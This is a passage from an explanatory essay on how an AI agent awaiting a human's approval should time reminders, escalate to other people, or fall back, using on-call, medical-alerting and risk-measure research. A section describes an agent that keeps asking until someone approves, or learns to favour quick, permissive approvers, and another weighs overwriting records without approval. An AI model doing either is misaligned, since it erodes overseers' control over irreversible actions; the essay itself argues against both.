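| 2 hours | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 28 min | 2 h |
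| 30 minutes | 48 min | 1 h 51 min | 2 h |
| 5 minutes | 42 min | 12 h 50 min | 2 h |

On the log-normal curve, hardly anyone answers within five minutes, and each reminder restarts the engineer's response time, so reminding too often can delay the answer. *First passage under restart for discrete space and time* (2021) describes a process that restarts too often as almost "frozen". On the engineer's curve, more reminders always help, but only because an answer can come in the first second.

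Even on the engineer's curve, reminders take up the engineer's time. An agent that sends one every five minutes sends nearly nine messages per question. If each reminder used up $10 of the engineer's time, the best interval would be about half an hour and the total cost would average $92, compared with $156 for the best plan without reminders, which was to fall back after eight hours.

### Slow or forgetful

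All these gains depend on the reminder producing a new, independent response time. Whether it does depends on why the engineer hasn't answered, which can't be inferred from the response curve alone.

The engineer's curve fits both earlier explanations, whether interest fades or some engineers are quick and others slow, each answering at a constant rate. If interest fades, a reminder that puts the question back on top restarts the curve and cuts the mean wait from two hours to 48 minutes. If engineers differ in speed, the mean stays at two hours, because the reminder reaches the same slow engineer, who is no more likely to answer in the next hour than before.

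The same problem affects the test based on the standard deviation. Some of the spread in Yahoo users' reply times comes from differences between people, and a reminder can't turn a slow correspondent into a fast one. Their standard deviation, 17 times the mean, therefore makes a weaker case for reminders than it seems to. The test should use the spread in one person's reply times to similar questions.

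Sleep is a clearer example of when asking again doesn't help. If the agent asks at 11 p.m. and repeats the question every half-hour, the engineer wakes at 7 a.m. to 15 reminders, none of which has brought an answer any sooner. One message sent at 7 a.m. would put the question at the top of the inbox just as well.

If the engineer has read the question and put other work first, repeating it may not change that decision. A reminder could raise the question's priority by adding something the engineer didn't know, such as that the shop is closed and losing $100 an hour. The first message should include such facts, but the agent may have left them out, or the situation may have become worse since.

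Reminders help most when messages get lost. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, and reply times for the rest follow the engineer's curve. The mean wait is infinite without reminders, but 56 minutes if the agent sends one every 30 minutes and each works as a fresh request. If a spam filter blocks everything the agent sends, reminders won't help, and the agent needs another way to reach the engineer, such as a text message.

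### A trial with overdue code reviews

The best evidence on people comes from software developers at Microsoft. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a service built to remind developers about overdue pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The service predicts how long each pull request should take and looks for those that take longer. If someone has worked on one recently, it waits at least 24 hours before sending a reminder. It then determines whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay and posts a comment that mentions that person by name. Each pull request gets only one reminder.

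In a randomised trial across 147 code repositories, the researchers assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to receive no reminder, a basic reminder that used only the predicted time, or the full version.

| | No reminder | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3,856 | 4,117 | 4,383 |
| Average time from opening to closing | 197.2 hours | 112.6 hours | 77.7 hours |
| Positive verdicts, among developers who gave one | – | 47% | 78% |

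The full version cut the average time by 61%. That average includes the period before the reminder, when the groups should have been alike, so the effect on the remaining wait was probably larger.

Choosing the right person and moment made a big difference. The full version's average was 31% shorter than the basic version's, and far fewer developers objected to it. When Maddila and colleagues examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks, they found that 130 were waiting for the author and 70 for a reviewer, so reminding the reviewer would have been useless in most cases. Predicting the right moment from the pull request itself was much harder. The predictions were off by 33 hours on average, compared with 36 hours for a rule that predicted the same time for every request.

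The trial may overstate the benefit. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who responds to a reminder puts off other work, possibly including another pull request. The trial randomised pull requests rather than people, so reminders may have made some requests in the comparison group wait longer. Closing a pull request can also mean abandoning it, and the trial didn't measure whether faster reviews were worse. Without medians, the averages don't show whether reminders sped up typical requests or mainly a few forgotten ones.

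Even so, a difference of almost 120 hours is hard to explain if reminders do nothing. Many of these developers had probably lost track of the request, which fits the fresh-start theory better than the theory of a mixture of people who each reply at a constant rate. The trial doesn't show how many reminders to send, since nobody got a second one. The delays in it were also days long, whereas the closed shop needs an answer within hours.

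An agent could run a similar trial by sending reminders for a random half of its questions that are still unanswered after an hour. On the engineer's curve, the chance of an answer in the next hour is 46% without a reminder, and 65% if a reminder works as well as a new question. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 200 questions still unanswered after an hour, which means asking nearly 600 in all. A single agent may never ask one engineer that many, so a company would have to pool results from many agents.

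### When reminders cause delays

In October 1986, data transfer between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and his collaborator Mike Karels traced such collapses partly to how computers retransmitted packets. When the network was busy, confirmations arrived late, so senders transmitted copies of packets that were still on their way. The copies added traffic and delayed confirmations further, which Jacobson compared to "pouring gasoline on a fire". In one test connection that began with a burst of packets, the sender transmitted almost everything at least twice and some data five times. Only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data.

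Engineers now call this a retry storm. It can outlast the surge that caused it, because the repeated requests alone may keep the system overloaded. They call this kind of self-sustaining failure metastable. Jacobson noted that a network is easy to saturate but slow to recover.

People can get into the same state. Suppose the agents at the thirty shops all ask one engineer for help at once. Each question takes 20 minutes to answer, so without reminders the last answer comes after ten hours. If every waiting agent sends a reminder each half-hour, and the engineer spends one minute reading each, the delay is much longer. After the first half-hour, 29 questions are open, and reading reminders takes up 29 minutes of every 30. The second answer takes another five hours to finish, and the last one comes after about 35 hours. If each agent doubled its interval after every reminder, it would send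 at most four, and the engineer would finish in under 12 hours.

Too many messages can also make people less likely to answer at all. Yahoo's users answered a far smaller share of their email on busy days, but busy days differ in other ways, so the extra messages may not have been the cause. In the Microsoft trial, 53% of the verdicts on the basic reminders were negative. Some developers complained that the reminders came when they were waiting for someone else or had worked on the request the day before. Even the full version annoyed one developer with a reminder during a vacation, because it accounted only for weekends and popular public holidays. An agent that sends useless reminders may teach the engineer to ignore an urgent one.

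### Two answers, or one that comes too late

An agent that asks twice may get two answers. Suppose the engineer replies "yes, overwrite" to the original question in the morning and says the same to the reminder after lunch. If the agent treats each reply as a new command, it will overwrite the records twice, and the second time it could erase orders that customers placed in between. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an address is idempotent, but adding $50 to an account isn't.

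Many useful actions have a further effect if repeated, so the agent should attach the same reference number to the question and all its reminders. The first answer closes the question, and the agent acknowledges any repeat without acting on it again. If the second answer contradicts the first, the agent should stop and ask which one stands, because the engineer may have meant it as a correction or may have been replying to the older question without seeing what had happened since.

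The master computer in Hayashibara and colleagues' example has the same difficulty. It reassigns a silent worker's jobs when suspicion is only moderate, so the worker may still be running and may return a result after its replacement does. If the worker is still running, its suspicion level drops back to zero when its next heartbeat arrives, and the master can put it back on the list. But the master can't undo the duplicate payment if both computers have paid the same supplier.

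A late answer needs similar care. Suppose the agent falls back to the old server after eight hours, and "yes, overwrite" arrives two hours later. The engineer was approving a change to the database as it stood when the agent asked, but the shop has since reopened on the old server and taken new orders, so the agent shouldn't overwrite it automatically. It can use the engineer's judgement about the mismatched records to plan its next move, and ask again only if something relevant has changed.

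If the agent has already proceeded and the late answer is "no", the agent should stop any work that depends on the action, undo what it can and tell the engineer what it has done. If the late answer confirms what the agent did, the agent should only record when the answer arrived.

The agent can prevent some of these problems by withdrawing a question as soon as it no longer needs the answer. Computers that use hedged requests similarly cancel the slower copy, although both servers may have started work before the cancellation arrives. An engineer may also be halfway through a reply when the agent withdraws the question. Marking the original message as out of date is better than sending a separate note, because someone reading an inbox from oldest to newest might answer the question before reaching the note.

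## When should someone else be asked?

The agent should ask a second person once the time she is likely to save outweighs the interruption to her. For the closed shop, that can mean asking her immediately or only after some hours, depending on how disruptive the interruption would be. Asking her saves less time if both people are asleep or if each leaves the question to the other. Companies that run online services around the clock pass unanswered alerts from one person to the next, a practice called escalation.

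### How on-call teams do it

An on-call engineer agrees to deal with urgent problems at any hour, often for a week at a time. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping large services running, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service that may be down for only 13 minutes a quarter needs a response well within half an hour. Many teams also have a secondary engineer, who on some teams receives the alerts that the primary engineer misses.

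Software usually passes an unanswered message to the next person. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* describes a system in which a company lists people in the order they should be contacted. The software messages the first person immediately and gives them a set time to acknowledge, 30 minutes by default. If they don't, it contacts the second, who might be another engineer, and then the third, who might be a manager, stopping as soon as somebody acknowledges.

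PagerDuty's *Being On-Call* guide recommends five minutes, which is stricter than PagerDuty's default. The reason given is that someone who can't acknowledge by then probably can't deal with the problem either, but the guide offers no data for this. The closest measurements come from volunteers who receive phone alerts about nearby cardiac arrests. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (van den Berg, Fourmentraux and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,749 such alerts in Auckland. Of these, 44% got a reply, and 84% of the replies came within five minutes and 95% within ten. A volunteer who had been silent for five minutes therefore had about an 11% chance of ever replying. That supports a short window, although volunteers, unlike on-call engineers, have no duty to reply.

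Faster on-call response costs more. According to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), Google paid engineers 33% of their normal rate for out-of-hours time on a 30-minute rotation and 66% on a five-minute one. For a $60-an-hour engineer, the faster rotation would add about $317 for each 16-hour night. It would save the shop at most 25 minutes, or $42, per question, so it would pay for itself only if the agent asked about eight questions a night. If the closed shop lost $1,000 an hour, one question a night would cover the extra pay.

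The list can also run out before anyone answers. PagerDuty lets a company repeat it up to nine times, then stops sending messages and leaves the problem assigned to the last person. With three people and 30 minutes each, that takes 15 hours, and by then the shop has lost $1,500. PagerTree's *Escalation Policies* describes a similar service that marks an alert nobody takes as "dropped". Datadog's *Escalation Policies* describes an option to mark the alert as resolved after the last repeat. An agent that checked only the status could mistake this for an answer. The agent needs its own time limit, because the shop stays closed in all three cases.

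### Acknowledging isn't answering

When the engineer acknowledges the message, the agent learns that they are awake and intend to deal with it, but not whether to overwrite the records. PagerDuty stops contacting other people at this point, so if the engineer then gets distracted, nobody else will hear about the question. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, a help page for the incident.io service, describes a setting that addresses this by restarting the contact list if the alert is still active some time after the acknowledgement.

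The agent should treat an acknowledgement as the start of a new wait with its own response curve. Suppose 90% of acknowledged questions get an answer at a constant rate of 2 per hour, and the engineer forgets the other 10%. The agent should then hold for up to 2 hours 18 minutes after the acknowledgement. By then the engineer has probably forgotten, so the response rate has dropped to one answer per six hours. An acknowledgement with an estimate, such as "after my meeting at three", would be more useful.

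### Two engineers on the same curve

Suppose a second engineer could also settle the question. She works independently of the first, and her reply times follow the same curve, S(t) = (1 + t)^(−1.5). If the agent asks both at once, the question is still open after t hours only if both are silent, which has probability

S(t)² = (1 + t)^(−3)

The mean wait, which is the area under this curve, drops from two hours to 30 minutes. If the response rate were constant, adding a second engineer would only halve the mean wait. It falls to a quarter here because most of the two-hour mean comes from a few very long waits, and the two engineers are seldom both that slow on the same question.

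The agent can also give the first engineer a head start of d hours. The mean wait is then

M(d) = ∫₀ᵈ S(t) dt + ∫_d^∞ S(t) · S(t − d) dt

With a head start of one hour, the first part is 35 minutes and the second is 15, for a total of about 50 minutes. The agent disturbs the second engineer only in the 35% of cases where the first hasn't answered within the hour.

| Second engineer asked after | Chance of disturbing her | Mean wait | Best choice if disturbing her costs |
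|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100% | 30 min | $33 or less |
| 15 minutes | 72% | 37 min | $45 |
| 30 minutes | 54% | 42 min | $58 |
| 1 hour | 35% | 50 min | $84 |
| 2 hours | 19% | 1 hour | $139 |
| 4 hours | 9% | 1 h 11 min | $258 |
| Never | 0% | 2 hours | – |

The last column comes from a comparison like the one for time limits. Let k be the cost of interrupting the second engineer, and suppose the agent puts off asking her for a very short time dt. With probability h(t) · dt, the first engineer answers in the meantime and the agent saves k. But if she would have been the first to answer, the answer now comes dt later, which costs c · dt. The agent should therefore ask her as soon as

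c · p(t) > h(t) · k

where p(t) is the probability that she would answer before the first engineer if the agent asked her now. At the start, p is one half and the first engineer's response rate is 1.5 per hour, so asking both at once is best if k is below $33. After an hour of silence, p has risen to 63% and the response rate has halved, so an interruption is worth up to $84.

If both engineers answered at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, the comparison would be the same however long the agent had waited. The agent should then ask both at once if k were below $100, and otherwise never ask the second. Giving the first engineer a head start makes sense here because that engineer's response rate falls as the wait goes on.

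Asking a second engineer can also be better than falling back to the old server. After eight hours without a reply, the agent can expect to wait another 18 hours if it relies only on the first engineer, but only 1 hour 8 minutes if it also asks the second. That shorter wait costs $113 on average, compared with $600 for falling back, so the agent should ask the second engineer before falling back unless interrupting her costs more than about $490.

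### When both are away

If the agent had asked both engineers at the start, only about one question in 5,800 would still be unanswered after 17 hours. That figure assumes their reply times are independent, which is often untrue of colleagues. If both live in the same city and the agent asks at 11 p.m., neither replies before 7 a.m., and asking the second engineer shortens the mean wait only from ten hours to eight and a half. Asking a colleague in another time zone who has just started work would shorten it to 1 hour 23 minutes.

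Google prefers to split a team between distant sites when there is enough work for both, mainly because night shifts damage people's health. It needs at least six engineers at each site for a team split between two, or at least eight for a team at a single site. People on smaller teams can at least avoid being unavailable at the same time. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation* describes its writer's 30-minute commute, during which it was hard to respond, and how the writer always arranged with the secondary not to travel at the same time.

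Shared workloads have a similar effect. The engineer's curve can come from a mixture of quick and slow reply rates. If both engineers are busy on the same days, and so have the same rate on any given day, asking both only doubles that rate, and the mean wait is one hour instead of 30 minutes.

The first engineer's silence can also be evidence about whether the second will reply. In the earlier example where 10% of questions never get an answer, the probability that the first engineer would never reply reached 51% after 3 hours 25 minutes. If those questions go unanswered because of public holidays, which both engineers take, there is only a 49% chance that the second will ever reply, compared with 90% if her absences are unrelated to the first engineer's.

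### When each leaves it to the other

People may also do less when they know that someone else could respond, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. O'Reilly's *Being on call* tells teams of three or more, "If you alert everyone, then you are alerting no one." PagerDuty warns that contacting too many people can confuse them about who owns a problem. Both are practitioners' opinions, and neither page reports an experiment.

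The effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of asking a second independent person. If knowing about each other slowed both engineers equally, asking both would still be quicker than asking one unless each took at least four times as long. If each ignored 10% of questions when asked alone, each would have to ignore about 32% when asked together for as many questions to go unanswered as when only one was asked. In *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, at least one volunteer accepted in 91.9% of 1,877 cases, so group alerts don't usually leave everyone waiting for someone else. But there is no comparison with alerts sent to fewer volunteers, so this doesn't show how much each one held back.

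A staged list largely avoids the problem, because only one person at a time is responsible. If the agent asks several people at once, it can name one as the owner and tell the others when to step in.

### Alerting volunteers to a cardiac arrest

Asking one person at a time would be far too slow in a cardiac arrest, where minutes matter. New Zealand's ambulance service uses a phone app to alert three nearby volunteers, then three more every minute until someone accepts or ten minutes have passed. (The Auckland article gives the gap as 30 seconds.) Van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues (2026) compared this policy with 26 others in *Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest*. They simulated 1,000 cardiac arrests and drew the volunteers' replies at random from 29,307 real alerts. Volunteers had accepted 18% of these alerts and never seen 55%.

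The table shows results for places with 30 volunteers within a kilometre. The survival figures would apply if all of the country's roughly 5,100 cardiac arrests a year happened in such places.

| Policy | Survivors per year | Alerts per case | Surplus arrivals per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No volunteers | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Current policy, in waves of three | 189 | 9.0 | 0.58 |
| Alert seven at once, then stop | 193 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
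| Alert seven at once and replace each refusal | 200 | 8.2 | 0.59 |
| Alert all 30 at once | 231 | 30 | 4.3 |

Alerting seven volunteers at the start works better and takes fewer alerts than the current policy of alerting them in waves, which sends many alerts too late. A refusal is more useful than silence because the service can immediately ask someone else.

The researchers don't recommend a single policy, because they know of no study that measures how far unnecessary alerts reduce volunteers' willingness to respond. They estimate survival with a formula based on the time until someone starts resuscitation, and acknowledge that existing volunteer schemes have not been proven to save lives. The simulation treats each volunteer's reply as independent of the others, but at night a whole neighbourhood may be asleep, and extra alerts would then help less than the table shows.

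The Auckland researchers chose to treat 100 surplus arrivals as equivalent to one death. With that weighting, the best fixed policy was to alert one volunteer if the ambulance would take six minutes, two if it would take nine and four if it would take twelve. The ambulance corresponds to the old server here, and it makes sense to ask more people at once when the alternative is worse.

They also calculated an optimal policy that could react to each reply. It stopped sending alerts after an acceptance and alerted a replacement immediately after a refusal, but it often did nothing in response to silence. The inaction after silence may be partly because they assumed a constant response rate to keep the calculation manageable.

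### When a dispatcher should step in

Food rescue charities collect surplus food from shops and restaurants and rely on volunteers to deliver it. A few minutes' delay does little harm, but the food goes to waste if nobody collects it by the pickup deadline. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*, worked with 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. Its app first notified volunteers within five miles. If nobody claimed the job within 15 minutes, it notified everyone available, and an hour before the deadline a dispatcher began phoning regular volunteers. The dispatcher's calls were timed from the deadline rather than from the request, which suits tasks where the loss comes all at once when the deadline passes.

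Shi and colleagues looked for the radius and the two times that would minimise

λ × (dispatcher interventions) + (notifications sent)

while keeping the share of jobs claimed by certain times above a minimum. The weight λ says how many notifications one intervention is worth. It plays much the same role as k in the engineers' example, because it puts a price on taking up a more valuable person's time.

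The researchers had records of 4,574 jobs and classed 749 (16%) as ones that no volunteer claimed without the dispatcher's help. Since the charity had always used the same times, they had to estimate what would have happened with different ones. They assumed that volunteers take equally long to respond whenever the message comes. If someone claimed a job seven minutes after a notification, sending it five minutes later would move the claim to twelve minutes after the original sending time.

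*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that the charity adopted the recommended scheme and that its rescues became more efficient. It also describes a randomised trial of a second system, which notifies the volunteers most likely to accept each job. This system significantly raised the share of jobs claimed. However, *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) notes that systems like this can leave some districts much worse served than others, and proposes larger notification budgets where volunteers are scarce.

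### Offering a kidney to many hospitals

A donated kidney deteriorates while it waits for a recipient. Transplant centres in the United States traditionally consider it in order of their patients' priority, and each refusal takes time. In *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025) report that a quarter of transplanted kidneys are offered to at least 73 candidates before someone accepts.

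Mankowski, Kosztowski and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating kidney allocation*, simulated a different rule for 12,933 kidneys, under which several centres receive an offer together and have the same hour to reply. If more than one accepts, the kidney goes to the patient with the highest priority. In the simulation, each hour of delay lowered the probability of acceptance by 5%, and a kidney was lost after 20 hours. Offering kidneys to large rather than small batches of centres raised the share accepted from 92% to 98% for lower-risk kidneys and from 65% to 89% for higher-risk ones. It also raised the number of offers the average centre had to consider from 10.1 to 16.8 a week.

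Berry and colleagues compared batches with the one-at-a-time system, using offers of kidneys from 16,408 donors. They trained a model to predict how many offers each kidney would need and made that the batch size. The average delay fell from 17.4 hours to 1.6. A more cautious version took about five hours but made only 14 surplus offers per kidney. They assumed that every doctor would have made the same decision under the new system. With more offers to consider, some doctors might make worse decisions or stop looking carefully, a risk they discuss but don't simulate.

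An agent could use the rule for settling several acceptances to choose between answers. For example, it could ask three people, give them all until noon, and follow the answer from whichever respondent knows the database best. This is slower than taking the first reply, but someone less qualified wouldn't decide the matter just by replying first.

### Whose answer counts

The calculation for two engineers assumed that their answers are equally good. If the second knows the database less well, relying on her faster answers can cost more than it saves. With a one-hour head start for the first engineer, the expected cost is $83 before counting the interruption, compared with $156 for the best plan with one engineer and the old server. The second engineer answers first in 22% of cases. If relying on her answer added a 1% risk of the $40,000 loss, the expected cost would rise by $400 in each of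 those cases, or $89 on average across all cases, which is more than the $73 saved. She could still help without deciding anything, for example by telling the agent that the first engineer is on holiday.

Authority matters as well as knowledge. A manager at the end of the list may have the right to approve the overwrite but know little about what the records contain, while a junior colleague may know the records but have no right to approve the change.

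If an engineer replies "don't overwrite", the agent has its answer and should not ask someone else. A volunteer dispatch app rightly asks the next person after a refusal, because a volunteer who declines only means "not me". An agent that kept asking until somebody said yes would defeat the purpose of asking. Suppose five colleagues would each wrongly approve a dangerous action 5% of the time, independently of one another. The risk of a wrong approval is 5% if the agent follows the first answer, but 23% if it asks all five and acts on any yes.

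The same bias can develop gradually. If an agent learns from experience whom to ask, and its training rewards finished tasks, it will tend to favour people who approve quickly and rarely object. This can happen without any intention to avoid oversight, because asking those people does shorten the wait. An agent that chose responders only by their reply times would have the same tendency, because checking records carefully takes longer than approving them unread.

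Kidney allocation shows how far practice can move from a fixed order when delay does harm, although the concern there is fairness, not permissiveness. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, studied donors whose first kidney went to a patient in the official order. Offers of the second kidney increasingly skipped that order. The first attempt to skip typically came at position 393 on the list in 2020 and at position 28 by 2024. The recipients did about equally well either way. But as Ashlagi and Roth point out in *Out of Sequence Offers*, allocation has to be fair as well as efficient, and good results for recipients don't show that skipping was fair to the patients who were passed over.

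A company can limit the drift by writing the list itself and letting the agent decide only when to move down it. When several people are equally qualified, the software can choose among them at random. The agent should also show each new person any earlier replies and who sent them, so that nobody unknowingly overrules a colleague.

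## Should the average or the worst case decide when an action cannot be undone?

So far, overwriting the records has carried a 5% chance of losing $40,000, so even an agent that only minimises average cost would leave them alone. The choice is harder when the irreversible step has the lower average cost. If the chance of that loss were only 1%, overwriting would cost $400 on average, $200 less than going back to the old server.

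An agent that minimises expected cost should now hold for five hours, then overwrite if no answer has come. The limit comes from the same formula as before, with $400 in place of $600, which gives 1.5 × 4 − 1 = 5. This plan costs $146 on average, compared with $156 for the best plan that ends on the old server.

That $10 saving is an average of unequal outcomes. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 68 are still open after five hours. If all 68 overwrites go well, the company is about $37,000 better off than with the old server. A single disaster costs more than that gain, and the chance of at least one is 49%. A company with many thousands of such questions can reasonably count on the $10 average, but a company with one database and $30,000 in the bank can't, because one disaster would ruin it before later savings could make up the loss.

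### Counting only the worst outcomes

The tail average addresses this by averaging the cost over only the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. Out of 100 immediate overwrites, the worst five typically include one that loses $40,000 and four that lose nothing, so the tail average is $8,000. Falling back always costs $600, so its tail average is also $600, which makes it the better choice. The exact percentage matters little here, because overwriting comes out ahead only if the average covers more than the worst two-thirds of outcomes.

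The measure is common in finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to minimise it. If X is the cost and q the share of outcomes, the tail average is the lowest value, over all choices of α, of

α + E[max(X − α, 0)] / q

For overwriting, the minimum is $400/0.05 = $8,000, at α = 0. The α that gives this minimum is also the value at risk, an older measure defined as the smallest amount that the cost will stay within with a given probability, here 95%. The value at risk is $0 for overwriting, because 99 overwrites in 100 lose nothing, and $600 for falling back. An agent that looked only at value at risk would therefore overwrite immediately.

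In their first article, Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary smoothly, which isn't true of a loss that is either nothing or $40,000. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to such cases. The first article also showed that if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor requires a certain return, minimising the variance, the value at risk or the tail average generally leads to the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters when losses are lopsided, as they are with a rare disaster.

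The tail average alone is a poor guide to how long an agent should wait. In nearly all of the worst 5% of outcomes, no answer came in time, so every hour of holding looks like only a loss. An agent that minimised only this measure would ignore the 65% chance of an answer within the hour and fall back as soon as it had asked, paying $600 when it could have paid $156 on average.

It is better to minimise the average cost subject to a cap on the tail average. A cap of $1,000 rules out every plan that ends in overwriting, since the lowest tail average among them is about $1,031. The agent should instead hold for four hours and then fall back, which costs $164 per question on average, about $19 more than the cheapest plan without the cap. Somebody still has to choose the $1,000 and the 5%, because the mathematics doesn't determine either.

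### Limits and bans

A chance constraint limits the probability of a serious loss without measuring how serious it is:

P(X > ℓ) ≤ δ

The company might, for example, cap the chance of losing more than $10,000 at 0.5%. Managers can understand such a rule, and an auditor can check it against the record. But it treats a $40,000 loss and a $40 million loss alike. A limit on value at risk is an equivalent constraint and has the same weakness.

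Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit their combined risk. Suppose the limit is 1.5% per decision. Two overwrites with independent 1% risks of disaster are each acceptable, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1.99%. After 100 such overwrites, a disaster is more likely than not. This is an instance of a fault that Rockafellar and Uryasev note in value at risk, which can be higher for a combination than the sum of the values for its parts. The tail average doesn't have this fault.

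A flat prohibition goes further: the agent may never overwrite without an answer, however small the risk appears. In the example, this raises the cost per question by $10, from $146 to $156. In return, nobody has to trust the agent's estimate of the risk, and the agent has no room to rationalise overwriting. If the agent believes that the risk is 1% but it is really 5%, holding for five hours and then overwriting costs $254 on average, $99 more than the best plan that ends on the old server. The prohibition is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the agent has made this mistake is more than about one in eleven.

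The objection to a ban is that it ignores how much harm the alternative would do. The harm is small when the old server is available, but without that server the agent would have to hold until someone replied, which might never happen. A ban also needs a clear boundary. "Never overwrite customer records without approval" is easy to follow, but "never do anything irreversible" would also forbid holding, because the shop can't get a lost hour of sales back.

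### Changing its mind at the fifth hour

The tail average has another difficulty, which averages don't share. Compare two plans that both start with five hours of holding.

| | Hold five hours, then overwrite | Hold five hours, then fall back |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, judged at the start | $146 | $159 |
| Tail average, judged at the start | $1,044 | $1,100 |
| Average cost still to come, judged at the fifth hour | $400 | $600 |
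| Tail average still to come, judged at the fifth hour | $8,000 | $600 |

Overwriting is better on average at both times. On the tail average, it is better at the start but much worse at the fifth hour, although all that has happened is that no reply has come, which the plan provided for. An agent that chose the first plan by the tail average would therefore refuse to carry out its last step.

The two judgements differ because they are based on different sets of outcomes. At the start, the worst 5% of outcomes come from the 6.8% of questions that are still open after five hours. Only 1% of those open questions end in disaster, so disasters make up just 1.4% of the worst outcomes, and the rest are uneventful cases that cost $500. By the fifth hour, the questions with prompt answers are no longer in the set. The worst 5% of the remaining outcomes then includes the whole 1% chance of disaster,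 which makes up a fifth of it.

The same happens with chance constraints. The first plan's chance of disaster is 0.07% at the start and 1% at the fifth hour, so under a 0.1% limit the agent could adopt the plan but could not then carry out the overwrite.

Researchers call such a measure time-inconsistent. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines this as rating one prospect less risky than another, then reversing the order later, given what has happened since. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), critics regard it as a hallmark of irrational behaviour. It also makes planning harder. An agent usually finds the best plan by working backwards from the last step, but *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) explains that this fails for tail averages because they don't combine across time as ordinary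 averages do.

One remedy is to keep the original standard by adjusting the share of worst cases that the agent averages over. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* describes a way to break the tail average into stages, with a risk level that depends on what has happened so far. The worst 5% of all questions correspond to the worst 73% of those still open after five hours. Overwriting costs an average of $544 over that share, which is less than $600, so the agent keeps to its plan.

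This is consistent, but unattractive for an irreversible action. A second agent that took over the task at the fifth hour would see the same silence, records and engineer, but it would apply the 5% standard afresh and fall back, while the first agent would overwrite. Overwriting would put the database in equal danger in both cases. The first agent accepts the risk only because, five hours earlier, an answer by now seemed likely.

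The other remedy is to build the measure from the end. *Time-Consistent Risk Measures for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017) states the condition for a measure ρ, a cost Z and any later time r:

ρₜ(Z) = ρₜ(ρᵣ(Z))

The agent first calculates the risk as it will stand at time r, then treats that figure as a cost and assesses it from time t. In the example, overwriting at the fifth hour has a tail average of $8,000, and the hours of holding add $500. More than 5% of questions reach that point, so the nested figure at the start is $8,500, against $1,100 for falling back. The judgements at the start and at the fifth hour now both favour the old server. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* reports that every time-consistent measure has this nested form, and that this form lets the agent plan backwards again.

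Nesting can exaggerate caution, because the agent takes the worst 5% of the worst 5%. If it reassesses every hour, the chance of silence in the next hour is always well above 5%, so it always assumes silence and never expects an answer. If the old server is available, the agent falls back to it immediately. If not, it compares a tail average of $8,000 for overwriting now with $8,100 for overwriting in an hour. It therefore overwrites immediately, which cannot be undone, even though the measure was designed for caution.

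A simpler arrangement avoids most of this. The agent can choose its time limit by average cost and apply a separate limit to the overwrite at the moment it would happen. If it knows it won't overwrite at the fifth hour, it shouldn't make a plan that depends on doing so. Its best plan is then to hold for eight hours and fall back, at a cost of $156, and it has no reason to change that plan while it waits.

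### What keeping the option open is worth

Irreversibility can justify waiting even for an agent that cares only about averages. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Claude Henry (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later, when people know more about its value. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value.

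The OECD's account of the idea lists three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The third matters because leaving a decision open adds no value if the person who makes it later will know no more than they do today.

In the database example, if the agent waits an hour without being able to receive an answer and then overwrites, the total cost is $500. If an answer can arrive during that hour, the average total cost drops to $200. The chance to learn is therefore worth $300, and waiting is $200 better than overwriting now. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how these two quantities relate. The $300 is the quasi-option value, the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. The $200 corresponds to the option value used in investment theory, which is the net benefit of waiting.

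The best-known rule of thumb comes from investment theory. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate at random. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They had already pointed out, in a 1982 working paper with the same title, that the usual rule of investing when benefits exceed costs ignores the value of waiting.

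An agent should not need the same margin, under which it would overwrite only when this looks twice as good as the alternative. The investor keeps getting new information because each day brings a new market price, whereas the agent is waiting for one message. By the fifth hour, the chance of getting that message no longer justifies waiting another hour, even though the agent still could.

The answer may also never come. If 10% of questions never get an answer, an agent that would otherwise overwrite should hold for about two and a half hours instead of five. By then, there is a 42% chance that no answer is coming. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that when the choice is between full development and none, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the overall decision. An instant answer would save the agent $400, so keeping the decision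 open can't be worth more than that. If the agent knew that no answer would ever come and had no other way to learn, keeping the decision open would be worth nothing, although the size of a possible disaster might still be a reason not to overwrite.

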